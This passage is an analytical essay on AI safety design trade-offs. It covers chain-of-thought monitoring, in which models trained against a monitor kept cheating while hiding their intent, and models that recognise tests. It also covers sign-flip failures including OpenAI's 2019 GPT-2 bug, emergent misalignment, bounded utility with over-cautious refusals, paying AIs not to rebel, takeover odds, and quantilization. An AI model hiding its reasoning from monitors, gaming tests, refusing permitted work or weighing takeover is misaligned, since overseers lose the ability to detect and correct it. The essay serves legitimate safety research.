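The evidence on Shah's side concerns process feedback, in which people look at a model's reasoning and catch errors that a check on the result misses. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark every step of a model's solutions to hard mathematics problems, and trained a grader on the marks. This grader picked a correct solution from many attempts about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for a grader trained only on final answers.

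Mathematics is the most favourable case, though, because a step in a proof is right or wrong whoever reads it. Shah argued that most reasoning has no such standard. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, also at OpenAI, 2025) studied cheating on programming tasks. A second model that read a reasoning model's written thoughts caught much more cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers trained the reasoning model to satisfy that monitor, it often went on cheating and stopped writing down that it meant to. So reading a system's reasoning helps as long as nobody rewards the system for how the reasoning looks. Process feedback, as Shah and Garrabrant discussed it, gives that kind of reward.

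Withholding knowledge makes oversight harder, because people can't easily correct a model on a subject it doesn't understand. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The models trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they handled other questions normally. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Even the token-filtered models did poorly at telling a text on neurology from one on infectious disease.

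By analogy, overseers might be able to teach a system that knows little about people to leave the subject alone. That fits Garrabrant's hope that overseers could at least tell thinking about physics from thinking about people. Rathi and Radford found that a simple detector could identify medical text inside the filtered models nearly as well as inside the unfiltered one. But overseers would struggle to teach such a system the finer difference between informing and misleading someone. Garrabrant wouldn't mind, since he doubted that anyone could police that difference anyway, but Shah would consider it a serious loss.

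Knowledge about testing is a narrower problem, and perhaps the strongest case for withholding knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often identified its situation as a test that its good behaviour was weak evidence. This tendency appears to grow with model size. The evaluator found the problem by reading what the model wrote, so oversight worked well enough to reveal that the test had failed. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might filter out detailed discussions of how overseers monitor a model's reasoning. This would remove a small and fairly precise body of text, much like the biology in *Deep Ignorance*, and would probably reduce ability very little. It might not help much either, since a capable model can infer that a strangely neat situation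 is a test without having read about tests.

None of these studies tests the same oversight on both a system that understands people and one that does not. Researchers could do this with the models from the experiment on scientific ability. They would give the models problems whose answers the researchers know but the human judges do not. In training, they would reward one copy of each model for correct answers, another for the judges' approval, and a third for the judges' marks on its reasoning. They would then count the wrong answers the judges approved. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument implies that the judges should approve fewer wrong answers from the model that does not understand people, especially when approval is the reward. Shah's argument implies that rewarding the marks on reasoning should reduce these errors more than withholding knowledge does, even in a model that knows people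 well.

The researchers should also test how well each model predicts the judges' verdicts before and after oversight. If the ignorant model matched the other after a few thousand marks on its reasoning, oversight would have removed its ignorance, and the choice between the two approaches would be starker than either man thought. Models of this size probably couldn't deceive anyone on purpose, so the experiment would measure mistakes that happen to please the judges and provide much less evidence about a system trying to fool them.

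## Whether teaching an AI human values brings the worst outcomes nearer

The filtering experiments were about what a model knows, while an older argument is about its aims. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes that developers keep the design of an advanced AI far from any design that would lead to an outcome worse than extinction.

His main example uses a function V, which scores every possible future exactly as people would. Suppose developers write V into an AI but aren't certain they have made the AI pursue it properly. An AI that pursues −V differs from the one they wanted by a single minus sign, and it would aim for the future people would hate most. A paperclip maker with its goal flipped would only try to prevent paperclips.

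V is also useful to an extortionist, because the most effective threat is to bring about the outcome where V is lowest. The threat works better the more accurately the AI has learned what people dread.

Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to extinction, because he thinks nobody could follow it. Any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed. Developers can only try to prevent the errors that would cause this, much as the maker of a calculator tries to ensure that 17 + 17 never comes out as −34. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much narrower set, because a system has to single out the states people fear most. Developers can therefore stay well clear of those states, and Yudkowsky thinks the stakes justify reducing even a tiny probability of reaching them.

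He doesn't say how to measure the distance between two designs, and that distance must depend on how developers build the system. A program with an explicit utility function might store the function's sign in one bit of memory. A trained neural network has no such bit, so how close it is to its opposite is an empirical question.

### What value learning would lose

Yudkowsky concludes that early systems should not try to infer human values in general. The goal of finding out everything people value picks out V, and anything that picks out all of V also picks out its lowest point. He would rather have an AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids side effects its operators have not approved. Such a system would not contain the information needed to work out which futures are worse than death, so flipping the sign of its goal could not make it pursue them.

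Much alignment research relies on value learning because, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out in *Thoughts on Human Models*, people find their values hard to write down. Yudkowsky's rule would exclude most of that research as a way to build the first powerful systems. A system that has learned values in general can fill gaps in its instructions. If asked to build a dam, it might guess that families would want to move the graves in the valley first, even if nobody had mentioned them. Yudkowsky's system would have to notice that flooding the graves was a side effect, stop, and ask. Asking is arguably safer, since the guess could be wrong, but it is slower and takes more of the operators' time with every task that affects people in ways nobody listed.

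The restriction still permits some value learning. Yudkowsky allows that an AI might learn a task from examples that people have labelled, as long as the labels don't distinguish among the worst outcomes. He also limits the rule to first-generation systems, so it only postpones general value learning.

### A decoy for a flipped system

Less drastic fixes would let developers keep V. One is to add a term, W, so that the AI pursues U = V + W, where W makes some meaningless event count as the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI covers the universe in these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it in paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to produce the paper, so W works much like the surrogate goal.

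Some made-up numbers show how small the loss from this could be. Suppose an AI controls 1,000 units of resources. Each unit yields +100 if spent on good ends and −100 if spent on the worst things in V, such as torment. Making one W event takes one unit and counts −200. A flipped AI gets +100 per unit from torment and +200 per unit from W events, so it makes only W events. An AI with the correct sign wants to prevent W events, but each unit it spends on prevention could have yielded +100 in good ends, so it will spend at most 2 units to prevent each one. If ten W events would otherwise happen, it spends at most 20 of its 1,000 units, or 2 per cent.

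Yudkowsky thinks the fix fails because the AI would delete W. Suppose the AI is designing its successor and sees some chance that the sign of the successor's utility function will flip. If the AI keeps W, a flipped successor makes 1,000 W events, which the present AI scores at −200,000. If it deletes W, a flipped successor creates 1,000 units of torment, which the present AI scores at only −100,000. The torment is less bad according to U, so the AI has a reason to remove the term that protects people from it. Yudkowsky describes this problem as the goal "not being reflectively consistent", meaning that an agent with the goal would choose to change it.

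He then proposes what he calls a patch to the patch. W should pick out a kind of event that people don't care about but that would happen on its own at least once in the history of the universe. The AI then has a reason to keep W, because a successor without it would let those events happen. If ten such events are coming in the example and each takes half a unit to prevent, a successor with W uses 5 units, worth 500, while one without W allows events that the present AI scores at −2,000. Keeping W gains 1,500 if the sign stays correct and loses almost 100,000 if it flips, so the AI keeps W only if it puts the chance of a flip below about 1.5 per cent. The AI might also prevent all ten events first and delete W afterwards, so new ones need to keep arising.

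The decoy offers some protection even if the AI would eventually delete it. An error made when the developers first build the system takes effect before any rewriting, and a flipped AI has no reason to delete the decoy, because the decoy is now what it most wants to make. But W doesn't help if an error reverses V alone. The AI then pursues −V + W, so it creates torment and avoids making the paper.

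Another AI safety researcher, Stuart Armstrong, apparently suggested a goal whose sign wouldn't matter. Rescale V to run from 0 to 1, and let X be something trivial that the AI can set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch. The AI maximises X × V. With the correct sign, it sets the switch to 1 and makes V as large as it can. With the wrong sign, it sets the switch to −1 and still makes V as large as it can. A working AI loses almost nothing by having this goal, but the instability returns. The present AI would give a score of −1 to a flipped successor that still had the switch, and a score of 0 to one without it, even though the one without it would have created the worst possible future. The present AI therefore has a reason to remove the switch. The trick also doesn't protect against extortion, because an extorter can still threaten to bring about the lowest point of V.

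### One label for death and everything worse

Yudkowsky's other easy fix is to withhold information from the AI. People labeling examples for it would give death and every fate worse than death the same "bad" label. They would also mark bad fates short of death as a single category, which the AI should notice and describe to its operators.

If the labels work as intended, the AI learns something like max(V, d), where d is the value of everyone dying quickly, so anything worse than d scores d. A flipped AI then gains no more from torment than from killing everyone, which is probably easier. Yudkowsky expects this to move a design substantially further from the worst outcomes, though he warns that some simple error might still lead the AI back to the true V.

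A reader commenting on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* finds it hard to imagine any way of learning what people value that doesn't reveal just as much about what they disvalue, since value is mostly relative. For example, to find out whether someone values not being in pain, you have to compare it with being in pain. The reader asks whether the AI is supposed never to produce this information, or to produce it but not store it.

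The single label partly answers this, because people could compare outcomes above the line without comparing any below it. It is harder to control what the AI infers from those comparisons. If it learns that a sprained ankle is worse than a bruise and a broken leg worse than a sprain, it may extend the pattern to outcomes below the line. Developers would have to test for this, and the obvious test is to ask the AI to rank those outcomes, which is what they were trying to keep it from doing.

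The other objection is that such an AI can't choose the lesser evil. If it had to choose between extinction and something worse, it wouldn't care which happened. The reader adds that the same indifference would show up in ordinary life, with a severely ill patient who is begging to die. An AI that asks its operators about hard cases could leave this decision to them, so the loss is small for a closely supervised assistant. The loss is much larger for an AI that has to act alone in an emergency.

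The single label also conflicts with other worst-case measures. Baumann's backup goal gives extra weight to preventing the worst outcomes, and a finite penalty for causing suffering works only if the AI can tell suffering from death. A developer who adopts the single label gives up both. The choice depends on whether a flipped sign seems more likely than an AI with the right sign that would cause vast suffering unless its goals included avoiding it.

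### The flipped sign of 2019

OpenAI's sign flip in 2019 was something like the error Yudkowsky feared, on a small scale. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the project, which used RLHF on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. One task was to continue a passage in a positive tone. The training was meant to maximise r − βD, where r is the predicted rating, D is how far the model has drifted from its original way of writing, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The penalty kept the text close to ordinary English.

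While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, r, and also the sign of the penalty for drifting, βD. Training therefore maximised −r − βD instead of r − βD. Flipping the whole expression would have given −r + βD, which rewards drifting and usually produces gibberish. Because the penalty still discouraged drifting, training pushed the model towards the lowest-rated text it could write in fluent English. The researchers had told their raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit passages, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep and found out only when training had finished.

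This fits Yudkowsky's argument rather well. The raters' instructions marked one kind of text as the worst, and the flipped model was trained to produce it. If raters had given every kind of bad text the same low score, the flipped model would presumably still have written bad text, but nothing would have steered it to that kind. The bug also shows that a reversed sign is often harmless. It took two reversals together to produce fluent text of the worst kind, and many other sign errors would leave a system that doesn't work.

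In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a 2020 online discussion, participants argued about whether the same thing could happen to a powerful AI. One considered a system that starts with no knowledge and is mistakenly trained on the opposite of its goal. This participant thought the system would most likely fail to learn at all, and put the chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million. Such a bug seemed possible to them if developers instead inserted a goal into a capable system that already knew a great deal about the world, but they seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Another participant lowered their estimate from about 1 in 3,000 to roughly 1 in 30,000, but still found that far too high for something so terrible.

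GPT-2 falls between these two cases. It could already write fluent English when the reward training began, and developers still train on ratings after a model has most of its general ability. Participants also asked whether a flipped system might hide the problem until it was too strong to stop. The reply was that skill at deception takes time to train, which is less reassuring if a model already has that skill from pretraining. But reward training changes a model gradually, and anyone who had read a few of GPT-2's outputs would have known that something was wrong.

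The bug is therefore decent evidence that competent teams make sign errors, but weak evidence that they would miss one in a system able to do great harm. Modest precautions could guard against such errors without requiring the AI to know less about what people want. One participant thought that an extra hour or so of reading the code would have prevented the bug. The OpenAI team proposed letting any rater halt a training run, as Toyota's workers can stop a production line.

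### When a narrow lesson spreads

A model can also turn bad without anyone reversing a sign. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a well-behaved OpenAI model, on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave vicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the team called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told people to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two comparison models that did not show the effect, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code framed as educational.

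How often it happened depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that the original team chose afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model on secure code and, separately, on insecure code, and ran each training twice with different random seeds. They then had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. One sentence was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, wrote after training on secure code that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure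 code it wrote that it would hunt the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life before shooting them.

That completion is more worrying than a general loss of restraint, because it describes cruelty for its own sake. But the effect appeared only in GPT-4o and, on both seeds, in 2 of the 12 open models, which had 235 and 671 billion parameters. Larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), which suggests that the problem won't go away as models grow, though the correlation rests on 13 models.

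Models that began better aligned also lost more (a correlation of −0.60, which held after allowing for size). DeepSeek-V3.1 comes in two versions, a raw one and one that its developers had trained further to behave as an assistant. Training on insecure code lowered the raw version's score by about 1.8 points on average and the assistant's by about 3.7. Yudkowsky's near-miss argument holds only if the better-aligned model ends up lower than one that nobody had aligned. The larger drop doesn't show that, because a model that starts higher has further to fall. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves suspect that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to further training.

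There is some evidence that good and bad conduct lie along a single direction inside these models, which would make the idea of a neighbouring opposite literal. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work that found such a direction, shared by misaligned models and the models they came from. *Follow the Gradient* describes work that found that different kinds of harmful training converge on a shared representation of general misalignment, which is more stable and fits the training data better than a narrow one would. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a solution that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned overall, but found no strong example.

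Researchers still disagree about why training a model on something narrow changes its behavior more widely. Domingues and colleagues describe three explanations: the training may strengthen a bad character the model could already play, the model may pick up on the intent its data implies, or the cause may lie in the training process. The first would count against withholding values, because a model can learn to play villains from ordinary human text. Developers who skipped the value training would still have a model that could play villains, without whatever protection the training gave.

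The practical fixes again sacrifice little, at least for code. The models usually mastered the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases in which an open model became misaligned, stopping training early prevented this and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. Stopping early did not work when the harmful lesson was closer to the behaviour being tested. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the sentence test, and none could keep 90 per cent of what it had learned without becoming misaligned.

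None of this measures how likely an outcome worse than extinction is. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. Their test covers eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humanity, but none distinguishes wanting people dead from wanting them to suffer. The models also only wrote text, and completing a sentence sadistically does not show that a model would pursue cruelty through a long plan, against resistance and with some harm to its other aims.

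### Almost right

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues on his website Reducing Suffering that an AI with nearly human values could be worse than one with entirely alien values. As developers move an AI away from a goal like making paperclips and towards what people care about, they make a near miss more likely, and any creatures the AI then creates are more likely to resemble the ones people sympathise with.

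Tomasik gives an example from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. The man who replied meant to call it illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and his advice let hackers into the account of the campaign's chairman. This almost correct reply did damage that either a correct reply or gibberish would have avoided.

He describes two ways that giving an AI human values could fail. In SignFlip, the AI pursues the exact opposite of human values. In MisconfiguredMinds, the AI misunderstands happiness and builds minds that are depressed, anxious or psychotic, much like the wretched human-like beings in Gloor's example. He expects far less suffering per mind in the second case, because nobody is trying to cause it. Different values would protect against each failure. An AI that valued happiness and gave no weight to suffering would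 do little harm if its sign flipped, since it would only remove happiness. An AI that cared solely about preventing suffering would never set out to fill the universe with minds, but a flipped version would be as bad as possible.

The trade-off looks worst for people who want to prevent suffering. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering can remove at most that millionth, whereas a flipped AI would create the whole amount, so the teaching does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is above one in a million. One participant in the 2020 discussion gave the same figure as the upper limit for a much more forgiving scenario, so a person who accepted both figures could hardly say whether the teaching would do more harm than good. But the result depends entirely on the default. If the future would otherwise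 contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, the break-even chance rises to one in a thousand. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether its conclusion is true.

Near misses can also be harmless. In the same OpenAI project that produced the flipped sign, a model trained on 60,000 human judgements of summaries learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, because the raters preferred that. The training had missed what the researchers wanted, but the result was merely dull summaries.

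Baumann and Gloor debated the wider claim in the comments under *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. Gloor wrote that if nobody ever tried to align AI, the worst failures would not arise, and that these arguably account for most of the expected harm. Baumann was less sure, because an AI with completely alien goals might cause vast suffering as a by-product, or come into conflict with other AIs, including aligned ones. He accepted that some designs might be worse than both a fully aligned and a fully misaligned AI, but did not find it obvious that trying to align AI makes those designs more likely. Baumann also expects strong commercial pressure towards alignment, since a powerful system that doesn't reliably do what its owner wants has little economic use. If he is right, an AI that nobody tried to align is unlikely anyway.

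Tomasik shares some of Baumann's doubts. He pictures the risk of a near miss as a hump, close to zero when nobody tries to align AI, highest at some partial level of alignment, and zero when alignment is perfect. This shape matters for how researchers should spend their effort, but it covers only near misses. An AI that misunderstood happiness might still have absorbed enough human values to spare its creatures the worst agonies, while a paperclip maker would run simulations full of agony if they were useful. Other near-miss AIs might misunderstand which things can feel, and create fewer beings able to suffer than an aligned AI would. Tomasik still thinks SignFlip, and more realistic errors close to it, could be so terrible that near misses would be the greater danger even if such errors were unlikely, though he says he doesn't know enough to hold a firm opinion.

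## What bounded goals give up

Tomasik's near misses come from mistakes about what an AI should value. Bounded utility, another worst-case measure, caps the score an AI can get from the things it values, so beyond some point, more of those things add almost nothing to the score.

Bounded goals appeal to people who fear vast suffering mainly because they allow a penalty for causing suffering to work. In *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, Baumann suggests adding such a penalty to an AI's goals and making it strong enough to outweigh the rest. He notes in a footnote that if the rest has no upper limit, the penalty would have to be infinitely strong to work reliably.

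Suppose an AI gets one point for every paperclip and loses a million points if it causes suffering on a large scale. It will cause the suffering whenever that yields more than a million extra paperclips. Developers could raise the penalty to a trillion points, but an AI with a galaxy's worth of metal could make more than a trillion extra paperclips. If paperclips can never earn it more than one point in total, a two-point penalty is enough to stop it from doing anything it is certain would cause the suffering.

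An infinite penalty would not solve the problem, because nearly every action has some tiny chance of contributing to suffering, and infinity times any probability above zero is still infinity. Nearly all the AI's options would look infinitely bad, so the penalty couldn't help it choose between them.

### What it takes to deter

In practice, harm is seldom certain. Let G be what the AI would gain from an action compared with a safe alternative, p its estimate of the chance that the action causes the harm, and D the penalty. The action is worth G − pD to the AI, so the AI declines it when pD is greater than G. Suppose a ceiling keeps G at 1 or below, and developers want the AI to turn down any action with a 0.1 per cent chance of harm. D must then exceed 1,000 (1 / 0.001).

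With that penalty, the AI refuses every task whose estimated risk is above 0.1 per cent. It is much stricter with ordinary tasks because it gains less from them, and it refuses a task worth 0.01 if it puts the risk above 1 in 100,000. Suppose a drug company asks it to simulate a large piece of brain tissue for a task of that value. The AI can't rule out that the simulation would feel pain, and if it estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000, it will refuse.

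The AI acts on its own estimates, so false alarms stop work just as real dangers do. If it overestimates the risk of 2 per cent of harmless tasks, it turns down 200 of every 10,000 such tasks. A better detector of suffering would reduce the number, but Baumann notes that building one would be easier with a technical definition of suffering, and philosophers have only vague descriptions. He cites a Cambridge system that assesses pain in sheep as an example of progress. He also suggests having the AI watch for something easier to recognise, such as the creation of new sentient beings, and ask people for approval when it sees a risk. A false alarm would then take up someone's time, but the task could still go ahead.

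Designers must also decide whether the penalty covers all suffering or only suffering that the AI causes. If it covers all suffering, an AI with a penalty of 1,000 would sacrifice its entire main goal to make vast suffering 0.1 percentage points less likely, and might interfere with anyone it considered a risk. A large penalty also makes a sign flip worse, because the flipped AI would gain 1,000 from causing the suffering and at most 1 from anything else. Yudkowsky had this danger in mind when he wanted developers to keep such information out of early systems.

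Baumann's alternative to a ceiling is a "moral parliament", in which goals get votes instead of points. A faction opposed to suffering could hold a large share of the votes, perhaps a majority, and the main goal couldn't gain votes however many paperclips were at stake. Designers would have to decide how many votes the faction gets on questions that have little to do with suffering, since its votes there reduce the main goal's influence.

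### Sure things and long shots

A ceiling also changes how an AI handles ordinary risk. One simple bounded function is u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/100), where x is the number of units the AI produces. It gives 0.63 for 100 units and 0.993 for 500, and it never reaches 1.

Suppose this AI can choose between a sure 500 units and a 90 per cent chance of 5,000, with nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 4,500 units, nine times as much, and most employers would want the AI to take it. But 500 units already score about 0.993 and 5,000 score almost exactly 1, so the gamble is worth only about 0.9 and the AI takes the sure 500. It would gamble only if the chance of success were above 99.3 per cent.

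Now suppose the AI can choose between a sure 100 units and a 1 per cent chance of 100,000. The gamble averages 1,000 units, but the AI values it at only 0.01 and the sure 100 at 0.63, so it takes the sure 100. If the gamble is an attempt to take over a data centre, people should be glad of that choice. The same curve produces both this choice and the earlier one, so developers can't have this kind of caution without some of the earlier kind.

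Forethought uses this formula, with x as the AI's wealth in dollars, to argue that people could buy off a misaligned AI cheaply. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. The universe scores almost 1, so rebelling is worth about 0.5. Suppose it also thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people would keep a promise to pay it $394. That sum scores 0.98, and 0.51 × 0.98 is just above 0.5, so the AI prefers the promise. Without a ceiling on the score, some prize would always be large enough to make rebelling the better choice, however unlikely the AI was to win it.

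With this function, an AI that turns down one such gamble will also turn down a hundred independent ones offered together, even though luck evens out over that many. Taking all hundred of the 5,000-unit gambles would yield about 450,000 units, with a negligible chance of ending up with less than the sure 50,000, but the AI still prefers the 50,000. Forethought sees this as an advantage, because an AI that became bolder as the gambles added up might decide that rebellion was worth the risk.

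The loss depends heavily on how quickly the curve flattens. If the 100 in the formula becomes 1,000,000, the AI takes the 90 per cent chance of 5,000 and is almost risk-neutral in gambles of a few thousand. Forethought calculates that the payment that keeps it from rebelling then rises to about $3.94 million, or a wage of roughly $1,000 a day. But if the curve flattens sooner, the AI begins to prefer small, nearly certain gains from bad behaviour. An extremely cautious AI would choose a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 over a 51 per cent chance of earning $394, while the AI in the first example would do the work.

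Forethought also suggests avoiding much of the loss by putting the ceiling on the AI's own wealth instead of its work. Most hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, so their employers design bonuses that make them bolder with the fund's. Bonuses can do the same for an AI facing the gamble above. Suppose the employer pays the AI $69.31 if a project yields 5,000 units, $5.13 if it yields 500, and nothing if it fails. These payments score 0.5 and 0.05. The gamble now scores 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, on average and the sure thing scores 0.05. That is the same nine-to-one ratio as their average yields, so the AI gambles.

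A misaligned AI might even be more useful if it were risk-averse than if it were risk-neutral. Suppose a safety task would cut its chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent. Forethought calculates that a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 per cent of the universe to do the task properly, while a risk-averse one would want $1.99.

Payment has to depend on results, though, and good results are hard to recognise in fields such as alignment research. Forethought suggests audits, debate between AI systems and paying later, when people can judge the work. The arrangement also assumes that pay is the AI's main motivation. An AI that cares about a project for its own sake, and whose utility curve for the project has the same shape as its curve for money, will still want to avoid risks with the project.

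### A ceiling without a floor

Forethought's function has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit. Below zero it drops faster and faster, reaching about −485 million at −2,000 units. Forethought gives the example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. The AI will give up a near certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones, because that chance lowers its expected score by about 4.85 and blue paperclips can add at most 1.

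This matters a great deal for outcomes worse than extinction. Forethought considers a cautious AI that cares only about human welfare, so its caution applies to welfare. If people told it to do something that would almost certainly benefit everyone but would very slightly raise the risk of a hellish future, it might refuse. It might even try to drive humanity extinct, because that would rule out anything worse. If it succeeded, a measure designed to prevent the worst futures would have caused extinction, which most people wanted even more urgently to prevent.

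Forethought argues that payment would often keep such an AI obedient, because the AI could spend its wages making a catastrophe milder, which is worth almost as much to it as preventing one. Suppose an instruction multiplies the risk of catastrophe by k, and the AI thinks there is a probability s that it could collect and spend its pay in a catastrophe. Obeying changes the risk of a catastrophe that nobody has made milder by a factor of k × (1 − s), and the AI obeys as long as that factor is below 1. It therefore tolerates up to a doubling of the risk if s is 50 per cent, and up to a tenfold increase if s is 90 per cent. When the starting risk is very low, an innocent instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9 per cent sure that it could collect and spend its pay.

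Forethought concludes that companies should combine this kind of caution with following instructions within fixed limits, not with a goal of maximising welfare. The catastrophe the AI tries to avoid would then be some gross act of disobedience. That seems sensible, but anyone who wanted an AI that cares directly about how well people's lives go would have to give that up.

Adding a floor would stop the AI from giving tiny risks too much weight. The fixed penalty D works like a floor, because an AI that expects to incur it anyway loses nothing more by making the harm ten times larger. Designers must therefore choose between an AI that reacts too strongly to remote chances of the worst outcomes and one that has no reason to limit further harm once a bad enough outcome is certain. A very low floor reduces both problems for moderate harms, but the AI's behaviour in extreme cases will still depend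 on where the floor is set.

### Spare resources

An AI with a bounded goal can keep working after it has probably met the goal, because it can still become more certain that it has. Suppose an AI scores 1 if it has made 1,000 paperclips and 0 if it hasn't. It makes them, counts them, and is 99 per cent sure that it has made enough. A second count makes it 99.9 per cent sure. It could then build better cameras, guard the paperclips, or investigate whether its memory is reliable. Because each step adds a little to its expected score, it has no reason to stop under this goal.

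Designers could penalize the AI for using resources, so that it stops when the penalty for another check exceeds the benefit. The penalty is a separate rule with its own difficulties, much like the low-impact rules that Shah thought would leave developers with too little information about what people want.

The ceiling does make a takeover much less attractive. Suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of getting its 1,000 paperclips if it leaves people in charge, and is certain to get them if a takeover succeeds. It will attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is above 99 per cent. An AI without a ceiling that could make a billion times as many paperclips after a takeover would attempt one even if it thought the chance of success was only about one in a billion. Forethought accepts that its proposal fails for AIs powerful enough to be nearly sure of winning, and hopes that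 people can strike deals with earlier ones. It also concedes that an AI with no interest in acquiring resources might be better, but thinks one would be hard to train, because resources help with almost any goal and training tasks will reward getting them.

Gloor warns that if a bounded AI does take over, it could use its spare resources in ways that cause suffering. His example is a "paperclip protector", which cares only about keeping one paperclip safe. It has far more to spare than a paperclip maximiser for worker programs that might suffer, and for simulations of evolving life that it runs to learn how common aliens are. The maximiser has less to spare because every computer it builds uses metal that could have become paperclips.

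Suppose each AI controls 1,000 units of resources, and 1% of the units used for computing cause suffering. The maximiser might use 20 units for computing and turn the rest into paperclips, so 0.2 units cause suffering. The protector needs one unit for its paperclip and might use the other 999 for computing that makes the paperclip slightly safer, so about 10 units cause suffering, or 50 times as much. Gloor gives only the reasoning, and these numbers are invented to illustrate it.

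He also applied it to AIs that care only about their own reward signal. Citing Bostrom, he argued that a clever AI of this kind would colonise other galaxies for protection, for research and to keep its options open, even though it could set the signal to its maximum and do nothing else. He therefore thought safety work on reinforcement learning could be especially valuable, and recommended steering away from protector types in general.

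Gloor adds in a footnote that protectors may be easier to compromise with. A protector with galaxies to spare might let a paperclip maximiser use them in return for some benefit, perhaps a promise to leave the protector's own paperclip alone. With the spare resources put to another use, suffering might fall back towards the maximiser's level.

Spare resources could also help. A protector that disliked suffering even slightly could use slower, painless programs everywhere, because it would have no better use for the time or resources. A ceiling might therefore lead to the best of the misaligned outcomes if the penalty for suffering survives, and to one of the worst if it doesn't. Forethought's reasons for optimism suggest that the bad combination is more likely. It thinks caution about resources could survive failed alignment because it is a simple trait that developers can reward accurately.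 A penalty for suffering is neither simple nor easy to reward accurately while nobody can say precisely what suffering is.

However, a ceiling may prevent many takeover attempts. If it cut the chance of a successful takeover from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, it would reduce expected suffering unless the bounded AI caused more than ten times as much suffering after winning as an unbounded one would. In the invented example it caused 50 times as much, so the case for a ceiling depends on how much one trusts Gloor's reasoning about spare resources.

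### Choosing among good actions

Satisficing, an older idea for avoiding extremes, means accepting any option that is good enough. It gives an agent no reason to choose a harmless option over a dangerous one if both meet the threshold. A satisficer asked to earn a million dollars might build a second AI that tries to earn as much as possible, since that would very probably meet the target.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful version, quantilization, in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it works. Designers start from a base distribution, a list of possible actions weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take each one. The system ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, q, which is the top 1 per cent when q = 0.01. Asked to lower cancer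 rates, a maximiser might infect people with something that kills them before they get cancer. Few doctors would propose that, or propose building a maximiser to do the job, so a quantilizer that draws on what doctors do would rarely choose either.

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions makes each of them 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution and rules out the rest. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, provided that harm is never negative. If the base distribution is people's actions, which lead to disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes disaster at most one time in 10,000, and reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1 per cent. Taylor also shows that no other method with the same limit on expected harm achieves higher expected utility.

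A quantilizer's guarantee holds even if its utility function is wrong. With a flipped sign, it would choose among the worst 1 per cent of ordinary actions, and its expected harm would still be at most 100 times the ordinary level. A penalty against suffering gives no such protection, because a flip turns it into a reward. The drift penalty in OpenAI's 2019 project worked a little like quantilization. It kept the flipped model to text that the original could plausibly have written, though to about the worst of that text. A base distribution drawn from human behaviour would include some cruelty, and the guarantee only limits how much more common that cruelty becomes.

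Developers give up the best action. Suppose the quality of human engineers' bridge designs follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The top 1 per cent average about 140, and the best of a million designs would score about 173. In Shah's terms, choosing from the top 1 per cent supplies less than 7 bits of information about which design people want. Developers can make q smaller, but the guarantee weakens at the same rate. At q = one in a million, the limit on the risk of disaster in this example is 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Yet a system meant to find a cure nobody has thought of may need a plan that people would come up with less than once in a million tries.

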